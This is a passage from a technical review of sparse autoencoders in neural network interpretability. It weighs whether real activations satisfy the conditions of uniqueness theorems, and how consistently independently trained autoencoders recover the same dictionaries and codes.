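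These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. For automatically rated interpretability, they scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for predicting known concepts from a few coefficients, and 0.73 and 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. Explained variance was somewhat lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.85. Two SAEs with different frozen random atoms have essentially unrelated dictionaries, so scores this high can't show that an SAE has found the atoms the data determine, or that the data determine any.

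## Whether real activations meet the conditions

The uniqueness and recovery theorems assume that each data point is almost exactly a sparse sum of atoms, with well-spread atoms, varied supports, a known sparsity level and enough examples of every atom. Researchers can't check these assumptions directly on a network's features, because nobody knows what those features are, so they check the activations instead, or a dictionary that an SAE has learned from them.

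A learned dictionary can pass a test that the network's own features would fail. For example, if a network uses two features with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and an SAE merges them into one atom, testing the SAE's dictionary won't reveal the nearly parallel pair.

### The part that sparse sums leave out

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on real activations rescaled to length one. They report that a TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166 on Pythia-160M and 0.217 on DINOv2, a vision model. Their five-step encoder lowered these errors to 0.148 and 0.191. It had reached 0.001 on synthetic data with exact sparse codes. An error of 0.148 means that the reconstruction typically misses an activation by about 0.38 of its length.

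Residuals are similar in other networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists residuals for 14 sets of text and image representations, using 8,192 atoms. The residuals range from 0.19 to 0.40 with 32 active atoms and from 0.13 to 0.32 with 128, so quadrupling the number of active atoms reduced the residual by only 10–31%. The paper treats these values as small enough to justify a sparsity assumption. That may be reasonable for its purpose, but the uniqueness theorems require far smaller errors.

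The share of variance explained can also make an SAE look more accurate than it is. In some language models, one direction carries much of the variance, and SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that this direction contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. If it carries a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. With w = 0.8, an SAE that leaves 5% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 25% of the rest unexplained. A workaround the paper calls bypass cut the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested. SAEs still reconstructed the activations outside that direction better than principal components did.

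An SAE may leave a persistent error because it has too few atoms, even if the sparse model is correct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of missing atoms by fitting a linear map from the activation to the error. If two perpendicular atoms of length one, d₁ and d₂, generate the data and the SAE has learned only d₁, its error is z₂d₂ = (d₂d₂ᵀ)x, which is linear in the activation x. With many overlapping atoms the prediction would be less accurate, but missing atoms should still leave an error that is partly linear in x.

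In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. It explained less for wider SAEs, as we would expect if they had learned some of the missing features. But in the middle layers of the 2B and 9B models, the part that the map couldn't predict remained a roughly constant share of the total variance as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active atoms stayed the same. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable features. Recomputing the codes by optimisation reduced it only slightly, so weak encoders explain little of it.

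If this trend continues, widening an SAE at a fixed k will never bring its error to zero. The split doesn't show what causes either part of the error. A linear map from the activations would also partly predict dense noise, because the activations contain that noise. Still, later measurements by Nelson and colleagues and in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also show that a substantial error remains.

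### Curved features

The model x = Dz gives each feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that a pretrained language model contains many curved structures that affect its behaviour. SAEs often cover such a structure with separate atoms, each responding to a small part of it.

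Suppose a concept such as the time of day places activations evenly around a circle of radius one. With one active atom per sample and m evenly spaced atoms, the largest error is sin(π/m), which is 0.38 for 8 atoms and 0.03 for 100. Adding atoms can make the error as small as we like, so curvature alone doesn't prevent a close fit. But rotating all the atoms by the same angle gives a different dictionary that fits equally well, so the dictionary isn't unique even though the data determine the circle.

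Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with two active atoms and non-negative coefficients. Every rotation of the three also gives zero error, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose among these dictionaries.

The circle also violates an assumption of Nelson and colleagues' consistency theorem, that the coefficients on each observed support fill a region of positive volume. For two active atoms, this means the pairs of coefficients must cover some area, but as a point moves around the circle, its coefficients trace a curve, which has no area. Nelson and colleagues describe cases like this, in which k atoms represent fewer than k degrees of freedom, as pathological. The condition would hold if the concept's strength also varied, because the activations would then fill part of the plane. Even then, rotating the three atoms would change nothing,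 since their spark is 3 and the spark condition for k = 2 requires at least 5.

The evidence so far shows that curved features exist, but it doesn't show what share of a network's features are curved. A dictionary could be essentially unique for straight features but arbitrary for curved ones, and the average similarity between two runs wouldn't distinguish this from moderate disagreement across all features.

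### How well spread the atoms are

The consistency theorem also requires the approximate restricted isometry property for some δ below 1. Nelson and colleagues' score for this property averages (λᵢ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₈₀ for the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs. It can also be written in terms of cosines:

R = (1/80) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)² = (1/80) Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different atoms. Perpendicular atoms score zero.

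TopK SAEs scored 0.183 on Pythia-160M and 0.163 on DINOv2. Since there are 80 × 79 ordered pairs, these scores correspond to typical cosines of about 0.048 and 0.045, compared with about 0.036 for random directions in 768 dimensions. Encouragingly, the atoms that respond to the same input overlap only a little more than random ones do.

But the score is an average over eigenvalues, and δ depends on the most extreme one. Imagine 80 atoms that are all perpendicular except for two identical ones. The identical pair has eigenvalues 0 and 2, so R = 2/80 = 0.025. This is seven times better than Pythia-160M's score, yet δ is 1 and the codes aren't unique. For a set of 80 atoms, δ can lie anywhere between √R and √(80R). If the set scores 0.183, δ can be anywhere from 0.43 to 3.8, and only some of those values satisfy the theorem. The score is also averaged over inputs, so a badly conditioned set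 that occurs on few inputs barely changes it.

The score can rule out dependent atoms only if it is below 1/79, or about 0.013. By the averaging argument behind the Welch bound, sets drawn uniformly from 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions score at least 0.084 on average, even in the best-spread dictionary. So the score is useful for comparing dictionaries of this size, but it can't rule out dependence unless the atoms that occur together are far closer to perpendicular than those in typical sets.

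The score also depends on how the SAE was trained. When Nelson and colleagues added a penalty on R to the training of an otherwise identical SAE, its score on Pythia-160M fell from 0.183 to 0.114, while its squared error rose only from 0.177 to 0.179. The network was the same in both cases, so we can't infer from either score how well spread the network's own features are.

There is also indirect evidence of poor conditioning. Nelson and colleagues used matching pursuit to compute codes with dictionaries from different runs on real activations, and found that the supports agreed less well than those from the SAEs' own encoders. They argue that if a dictionary were well conditioned throughout, matching pursuit should be able to do at least as well as the encoder.

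### Opposite atoms

Some SAE dictionaries contain atoms that point in nearly opposite directions. For an exactly opposite pair, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2, just as for an identical pair, so δ is at least 1 and the consistency theorem doesn't apply. This is true even if the two atoms are never active on the same input, because the theorem combines the supports of independent inputs. For a pair with a cosine of −0.99, δ is still at least 0.99.

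Nelson and colleagues report that *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) found that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. *AbsTopK* attributes them to the rule that coefficients can't be negative, because a feature that varies in both directions, such as a scale from one concept to its opposite, then needs two atoms. The paper's own design allows negative coefficients, so a single atom can represent the whole scale.

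If opposite pairs took up much of a dictionary, allowing negative coefficients should free many atoms and reduce the error. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in tests on four language models. Nelson and colleagues found the reverse, with errors on Pythia-160M of 0.177 for AbsTopK and 0.166 for TopK. They suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict. It is therefore unclear how much of a typical dictionary consists of opposite pairs.

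*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains one way such pairs arise. When a variable moves along a single line and the L1 penalty is weak, the optimal offset b is the variable's median, because the median minimises the total distance to all the values. If the variable is at its lowest value in more than half the samples, that value is the median, so every deviation points the same way and one atom is enough. Otherwise the median lies between the extremes, and the deviations on either side need separate, opposite atoms, each active at most half the time.

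This matches a study of Gemma 2 by Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues (2025), which Dorrell discusses. They found opposite pairs among atoms active on 10–50% of tokens, and the pairs disappeared when the SAE allowed negative coefficients. In such cases, two atoms that look like separate features may be halves of one dense feature, which violates the sparsity assumption.

Opposite atoms can also distort the measurement of recovery, because dictionary similarity uses absolute cosines. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, every feature had a matching atom with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but for two features, that atom never became active when the feature was present. Bal traces such failures in good SAEs to pairs of features stored in opposite directions. The atom for one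 feature counts as a match for both, but with non-negative coefficients it can respond to only one.

### Features that occur only with others

The data can't determine an atom that is active only when another atom is, as the example of "poodle" and "dog" showed. Concepts in language often form such hierarchies.

Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty can't contain such a pair. The argument assumes non-negative codes and the best code for every sample, with no encoder, and asks whether any small change to the dictionary would lower the cost. Take two atoms of length one, dᵢ and dⱼ, at an angle θ. For a small positive ε, we can shift some of the work from dᵢ to the other atom without changing the reconstruction:

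zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ = (zᵢ − εzⱼ)dᵢ + zⱼ(dⱼ + εdᵢ).

This changes the average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, in three ways:

- The coefficients of dᵢ fall by ε·mean(zⱼ) on average.
- The second atom becomes longer by about ε cos θ. Rescaling it to length one raises its coefficients, which costs ε cos θ·mean(zⱼ).
- In samples where i is inactive and j is active, the new coefficient of dᵢ would be negative. We can prevent this by raising all the coefficients of dᵢ by εM, where M is the largest value of zⱼ when i is inactive, and adjusting the offset b to compensate. This costs εM.

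The change fails to lower the penalty exactly when

1 − cos θ ≤ M / mean(zⱼ).

A similar argument with ε negative shows that 1 − cos θ must be at least the smallest value of zⱼ when atom i is inactive, divided by mean(zⱼ). This lower limit is zero if the two atoms are ever inactive together. Dorrell's full condition covers all the other atoms jointly. It requires a vector of cosines to lie in the convex hull of the rescaled codes from samples where atom i is inactive.

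Suppose two features occur independently, each in 10% of samples and always with strength 1. Then M is 1 and mean(zⱼ) is 0.1, so the right-hand side is 10. Since 1 − cos θ is never more than 2, these features pass at every angle. Strongly correlated features can also pass if each sometimes occurs at full strength without the other. Two features that are never inactive together have a positive lower limit, so they fail if their directions are too similar. Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on simulated data of these kinds, and the atoms mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted mixing.

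If i is "dog" and j is "poodle", then "poodle" is never active when "dog" is inactive, so M is zero and the condition fails unless the two atoms are identical. Shifting more of "dog" into the "poodle" atom keeps lowering the penalty until "dog" is no longer active on poodles. If the original atoms were perpendicular and both had a coefficient of 1, the penalty for a poodle falls from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41, because a single atom halfway between them now represents the sample.

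This is feature absorption, with the learned "dog" atom responding to every dog except poodles and the learned "poodle" atom meaning "dog and poodle". Tang and colleagues showed that absorption is possible, and in this case it also lowers the penalty. Dorrell's example from real SAEs is an atom for words starting with S that doesn't respond to "short", because "short" has its own atom. Bal reports that in the original study of absorption, Chanin and colleagues (2024) didn't remove the problem by changing the SAE's size or sparsity.

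The "poodle" feature can distort the "dog" atom even when the dictionary leaves "poodle" out. Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that remain in the reconstruction error, which implies that if a missing feature occurs only with "dog", an optimal "dog" atom must tilt towards it, even if the two directions were originally perpendicular. A missing feature can stay in the error without tilting the learned atoms if it varies widely while each of them is inactive.

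### What it means for an SAE to pass

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. The test used about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used for training. Among the 3,700 atoms active on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 atoms and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

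The same SAE did worse on activations unlike those it was trained on. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On the original text, activations from layers 7 and 9 produced no violations, while those from layer 6 produced 22 and those from layer 4 produced 146. Layer 10 produced only 3, though the SAE no longer reconstructed the activations there at all.

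One atom responds to foreign words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it is active so widely that some grammatical atoms are active only when it is. On OpenWebText, one of these grammatical atoms was active 2,129 times, and the foreign-word atom was inactive in 2,115 of those cases. The dictionary was the same for both datasets, but only OpenWebText had supports that could separate these two atoms. Uniqueness therefore depends on the dataset, and code may determine an SAE's atoms poorly even if English web text determines them well.

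The results on OpenWebText are evidence that training came close to an optimum, but they do not show that GPT-2's own features have sufficiently varied supports. An optimal dictionary meets this condition whether or not the network represents "poodle" and "dog" separately, because absorption removes strict hierarchies during training. Absorption suggests that the network's own features often violate the condition, though this is an inference from how the SAE behaves.

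The pairwise test is also easy to pass. If "poodle" occurs in 1% of samples with strength 1, then one sample with "poodle" and without "dog" is enough to make M/mean(zⱼ) equal to 100. Testing many atoms jointly is stricter, since their separate changes can add up. Dorrell tested the 25 atoms closest to failing, each jointly with up to 100 others. None failed on OpenWebText, but 2 failed on general code and 3 on Python code. This search covered only a small fraction of the possible sets.

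### The wrong number of active atoms

Uniqueness theorems take the sparsity level k as given, but in practice researchers choose it, often by comparing reconstruction errors at several levels. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that setting k below its true value can make the wrong dictionary optimal.

Suppose two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, often occur together, but the SAE can use only one atom per sample. With the correct atoms, the squared error is 1 on samples that contain both features and 0 on samples that contain one. If the first atom tilts 10 degrees towards the second, the error on samples with both features falls to 0.66, while the error on samples with only the first rises to 0.03. The tilted dictionary therefore has a lower average error unless samples with both features are rare.

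Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active atoms learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an average of 1.8 active atoms. It moved away from the correct solution, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the feature they tended to occur with. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

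A larger test had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with k = 5 learned mixed atoms and had a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, restricted to the same k, had an error of 4.88, so anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, in their setting, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when k is too low. More data wouldn't help, because training minimises the wrong objective.

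Setting k too high also produced mixed atoms, but many other atoms were still correct. Lowering k from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many errors.

For real networks, they suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between all pairs of atoms, which was lowest at the true k in their simulations. Mixing correlated features into many atoms makes the atoms more alike, so this average rises. They trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and in both models the average rose sharply once k fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few SAE coefficients were also most accurate when k was near 200. Many publicly available SAEs use a k below 100.

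These two signs agree, but neither measures the true number of active features. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values of k that are clearly too low. At k = 750, some atoms in an SAE showed signs that k was too high, while others in the same SAE showed signs that it was too low, so a single k may not suit all of them.

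A larger k would also make the other conditions harder to meet. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic experiments, recovering codes from a known dictionary required about 2k log(m/k) dimensions. For k = 200 and m = 32,768, that is about 2,040. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048, so both would be close to the limit even with an ideal decoder. This comparison treats the SAE's size as the true number of features, which is unknown. Using the wrong m also causes other problems.

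### Rare features

Every recovery guarantee requires enough examples of each atom, and this condition is hardest to check for rare features. Engels and colleagues cite a study by Templeton and colleagues (2024) in which an SAE's chance of learning a concept, such as a particular city or chemical element, depended predictably on how often the concept occurred. This fits the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs mostly missed the rare atoms.

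Tests of the other conditions also leave out rare atoms. Even with the lower cut-off, Dorrell's tests covered 8,800 of the SAE's 24,576 atoms, so nearly two thirds remain untested. Atoms that occur in few samples also barely affect the average conditioning score.

Coverage depends on the variety of contexts in which a feature occurs, as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a feature appears 50 times in a training run. If all 50 occurrences come from copies of the same software licence, the feature always appears with the same other features and can't be separated from them using the data. If they come from 50 unrelated documents, there are 1,225 pairs of supports to compare, and some pair may well share only that feature. A useful test would therefore count distinct contexts, but researchers can do this only for features they already know about or that an SAE has found.

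It is harder still to test whether the coefficients on each support fill a region of positive volume. For k = 40, we would need at least 40 activations with exactly the same 40 active atoms just to see whether their codes span all 40 dimensions. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so many of the supports that occur in a training run may occur only once. Nelson and colleagues argue for the assumption based on the form of the encoder and a smooth distribution of activations, but they don't test it empirically.

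### Condition by condition

| Condition | Evidence from trained networks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are nearly exact sparse sums | Squared errors of about 0.15–0.22 on Pythia-160M and DINOv2; part of the error persists as SAEs widen | Measured: not met at the accuracy the theorems require |
| Each feature has one direction | Curved structures in language models, which SAEs cover with many atoms | Measured: false for some features; their share is unknown |
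| Atoms in use are well spread | Average scores of 0.183 and 0.163, compared with about 0.10 for random atoms; opposite pairs occur | Average measured and fairly good; worst case untested, and exact opposite pairs fail |
| Each atom occurs apart from its companions | No violations among 77 million pairs of learned atoms on training-like text; more on distant data | Frequent learned atoms pass a weak test; the network's own features probably fail where concepts form hierarchies |
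| Coefficients on each support fill a volume | An argument from smoothness; curved features are possible exceptions | Untested |
| The SAE uses the right k | Two indirect signs point to about 200 in two models, while many SAEs use fewer than 100 | Inferred: often set too low |
| Rare features have enough varied examples | SAEs learn frequent concepts more readily; tests leave out most rare atoms | Untested for most rare features |

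## Whether independently trained sparse autoencoders agree

Because we can't compare an SAE's atoms with a network's true features, we can instead train the SAE again from different random weights and compare the two results. If the activations determined a single dictionary and training always found it, the two runs would agree up to the order and scale of their atoms. If they disagree, either the activations allow several dictionaries or training doesn't reliably find the right one, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

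### What agreement can show

Agreement is harder to interpret, because two runs can make the same mistake. Suppose that in both runs a learned atom has cosine c with the true atom it stands for. Each learned atom is then a mixture of the true direction and an error perpendicular to it. If ρ is the cosine between the two errors, the cosine between the two learned atoms is

s = c² + (1 − c²)ρ.

Unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so ρ is near zero and s = 0.81 implies that c is about 0.9. If the errors are identical, ρ is 1, and the two atoms match perfectly however far they are from the true one. But disagreement between the two atoms does limit how close both can be to the true one. Since ρ can't be below −1, c is at most √((1 + s)/2), which is about 0.95 for s = 0.81 and 0.81 for s = 0.3.

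Independently trained SAEs could realistically share the same mistakes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too low a k makes a dictionary of mixed features optimal, and Dorrell's condition implies that an optimal "dog" atom under an L1 penalty does not respond to poodles. Better training would make runs agree on these dictionaries too. Shared starting weights can also make runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They think another group's success in matching atoms between neighbouring layers probably depended on this.

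Dictionaries from two runs can also disagree when both contain the true atoms. In Song and colleagues' test, the learned dictionaries had twice as many atoms as the data needed, and their similarity was 0.95 with the true dictionary but only 0.77 with each other.

In the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, consistency correlated strongly with recovery across methods and settings, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. But those experiments included no features that tend to occur together. Such features would make different runs more likely to make the same mistake.

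### From 30% of atoms to a similarity of 0.8

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They then matched the atoms twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. The two runs shared 42% of their atoms. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

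The similarities between paired atoms fell into two groups, close matches and nearly unrelated pairs. Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of atoms without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Song and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They found a dictionary similarity of 0.818 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms, trained on the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer) of Pythia-160M. The similarity was 0.790 for SAEs with 65,536 atoms on Gemma-2-2B.

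The contrast arises partly because one study reports a percentage and the other an average. With a mean similarity of 0.818, as few as 39% of pairs could have a cosine above 0.7, if all the others were exactly 0.7. The actual distribution was better than that, with 83% of pairs above 0.58. Song and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, whereas the other study required atoms to match in the encoder as well.

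Agreement probably also depends on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs on Pythia-160M. Peng and colleagues matched 91.8% of atoms between seeds in dictionaries of 512 atoms, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. But larger dictionaries don't always agree less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that an atom has a match in another run, meaning an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They call an atom stable if this probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

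The training recipes also differed. Song and colleagues tried several settings for each SAE design and reported the most consistent one. For TopK on Pythia-160M, this was k = 20, the smallest of six values. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that a smaller k increases overlap. They trained on 16 times as many tokens, and longer training increases overlap, so training length can't explain the gap. No experiment has varied all these factors together, so we can't say how much each contributes to the gap.

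Choosing k for consistency risks setting it too low, which could give dictionaries that are reproducible but wrong. On Gemma-2-2B, the most consistent TopK setting was k = 80, while the two indirect signs studied by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pointed to about 200. Song and colleagues themselves warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too small.

They recommend measuring consistency at several values of k, partly because recovery was highest at the true k in a synthetic test. That test had 40 atoms in 8 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. Any 8 linearly independent atoms can reconstruct every vector in 8 dimensions, so at the true k almost any dictionary could have fitted the data exactly. The test therefore provides little evidence about how to choose k when sparse codes are unique.

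### ReLU and TopK

The studies also disagree about which design is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. They cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries shared more than 90% of their atoms. The table lists the dictionary similarities from Song and colleagues alongside the GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared designs with about 60 active atoms.

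| Design | Pythia-160M, similarity | Gemma-2-2B, similarity | GPT-2, stable atoms | GPT-2, unstable atoms | GPT-2, variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 | 52% | 9.7% | 89% |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |

ReLU comes last in the first two columns and first in the next two. Atoms that rarely activate may explain much of the reversal. Song and colleagues found more of them in their ReLU SAEs, and these atoms contributed little to the average similarity. For example, if half the atoms stayed near their random starting directions, with a similarity of about 0.15, and the other half reached 0.8, the average would be 0.475. Choi and colleagues also trained ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M, and the codes from different runs correlated at 0.76, compared with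 0.69 for TopK. ReLU SAEs can therefore be consistent on this model with a suitable training recipe.

On GPT-2, the extra stability of ReLU came with worse reconstruction, but more stable SAEs don't always reconstruct worse. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active atoms explained as much variance as a TopK SAE with 80, and 3.8% of its atoms were unstable, compared with 11.8% for the TopK SAE.

A more stable design isn't necessarily more accurate. On Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, TopK recovered most of the true atoms and ReLU recovered none. An L1 penalty can also settle an ambiguity the same way in every run, even if the result is wrong. It does this, for example, when two atoms always occur together. This could make ReLU SAEs agree on atoms that the samples and sparsity alone don't determine, though nobody has tested whether it explains the GPT-2 results.

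### Similar dictionaries with different codes

All the figures so far, except the code correlations for Pythia-160M, concern the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues also compared which atoms the runs activated on the same input. The table shows their results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. In the last column, we convert the support overlap into the approximate number of the 40 active atoms that two runs share.

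| SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Support overlap | Active atoms in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 |
| AbsTopK with a conditioning penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 |

Two TopK runs with fairly similar dictionaries thus differ in 17 of their 40 active atoms on a typical activation. The overlap is far greater than chance, since two random sets of 40 would share less than one atom on average. But if someone explained a model's behaviour on one input by listing the active atoms, more than a third of the list would change with a second run.

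The five-step encoder made runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data. Here it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four, but it reduced agreement in both dictionaries and supports. On the vision model DINOv2, support overlap fell from 0.585 to 0.356. Because reconstruction improved while agreement worsened, Nelson and colleagues suggest that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, not the encoder's expressive power.

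Another explanation fits the same numbers. Real activations, unlike the synthetic data, contain a remainder that no sparse sum captures well. A more flexible encoder may fit more of this remainder, in ways that vary from run to run. If optimisation were the only obstacle, longer or better training should eventually make the runs agree, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why better inference helped in one study

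Choi and colleagues had more success with ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with per-sample sparse coding. They tested it on two vision and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, giving 36 configurations with three runs each. Dictionary similarity averaged 0.84, and the correlation between matched coefficients averaged 0.78. These scores were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six SAE designs.

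ConSDL's advantage over the best competing design was smaller, at 1.9% for dictionaries and 13.3% for codes, and it varied between models. On Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.85 for dictionaries, 0.8% below the best competitor, and 0.77 for codes, 1.1% above the best competitor. Code agreement improved most on the vision models.

One of the six competitors is called "iSAE", the name Nelson and colleagues use for the design in the third row of the table above. The main text of *Beyond SAEs* credits this iSAE to a different paper, but the appendix describes AbsTopK with the conditioning penalty and doesn't mention a five-step encoder. The appendix also lists the same computation per token for iSAE as for TopK, as we would expect from a one-pass encoder. Choi and colleagues therefore didn't compare ConSDL with the iterative encoder that had reduced consistency.

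Several differences could explain why iterative inference helped in one case and not the other. One is that ConSDL computes its codes with a fixed procedure that has no learned weights, so two runs with the same dictionary produce the same codes. The five-step encoder learns its weights separately in each run, so two runs can encode the same activation differently even if their dictionaries match.

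That doesn't explain why the dictionaries themselves agreed less. Better inference isn't enough in ConSDL either. With 12,288 atoms on Pythia-160M, sparse coding alone gave a dictionary similarity of only 0.29, and nearly 10,000 atoms were dead. Refitting the coefficients without the L1 penalty raised the similarity to 0.84 and removed the dead atoms. Adding the penalty on similar atoms lowered the similarity slightly, to 0.81.

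The last step, the penalty on similar atoms, was still worthwhile because duplicates can inflate the similarity score. Without it, about 3,200 atoms were near copies of others. When Choi and colleagues removed all duplicates above a cosine of 0.6, the score for the version with only refitting fell from 0.84 to 0.79.

The two studies also measure code agreement differently. Support overlap counts a barely active atom as much as a strongly active one, while a correlation depends mostly on large coefficients. The choice of measure can change which encoder appears more consistent. In Nelson and colleagues' results, the five-step encoder had slightly lower support overlap than plain TopK, but its codes from different runs were closer together, at 0.30 of the average code length compared with 0.49 for TopK. A fair test would run both iterative methods on the same activations and score them with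 both measures.

### Which atoms recur

Similarity between runs varies widely around the average, and how often an atom is active explains part of the variation. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, atoms active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs. The average was 0.84 for atoms active on roughly 50 to 1,200 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent atoms. Paulo and Belrose found the same general pattern, but also found many frequent atoms that no other run shared.

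Gerasimov and colleagues studied 96 TopK SAEs that were trained on GPT-2 and differed only in their starting weights. On average, an atom had about a 75% chance of recurring in another run. Most atoms recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. Unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable atoms by setting some of their coefficients to zero and measuring the effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-word predictions. Because unstable atoms activate more weakly and less often, they removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the unstable atoms still did much less damage. Stable atoms therefore carry most of the information that matters on average, though a rare atom could matter a great deal on a few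 inputs without much effect on the average.

The unstable atoms may vary partly because they barely affect the loss, so training only weakly constrains their directions. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable atoms fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

Stable and unstable atoms also respond to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of automatically written descriptions of unstable atoms and 11% of those of stable atoms, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. A typical unstable atom responds to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 told the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

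An atom can have an accurate description and still not recur in another run. One atom in Paulo and Belrose's study responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Checking whether atoms recur can reveal that they don't reflect anything the model learned, even when their descriptions score well. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on GPT-2 with random weights. Many atoms still received descriptions with high scores, but very few recurred. The recurring atoms in the trained model therefore reflect something that GPT-2 learned, though this doesn't show that each one is a separate feature.

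### Different atoms, similar subspaces

When an atom fails to recur, the second run may still represent the same part of the activation space with different atoms. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the stable and unstable atoms. Effective rank is the number of dimensions a group of atoms spreads over, with less weight given to dimensions in which the atoms vary little. For equal numbers of atoms, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for the unstable group and about 620 for the stable group, out of a possible 768.

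They then found that the main directions spanned by the unstable atoms in one run accounted for the unstable atoms in another nearly as well as they did within a single run. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms by their direction also worked almost as well on other runs. So the unstable atoms come from a reproducible region, even though individual ones don't reappear in other runs.

However, the region is large. A random 450-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. A researcher who knows only that an atom lies in that region knows little about its meaning.

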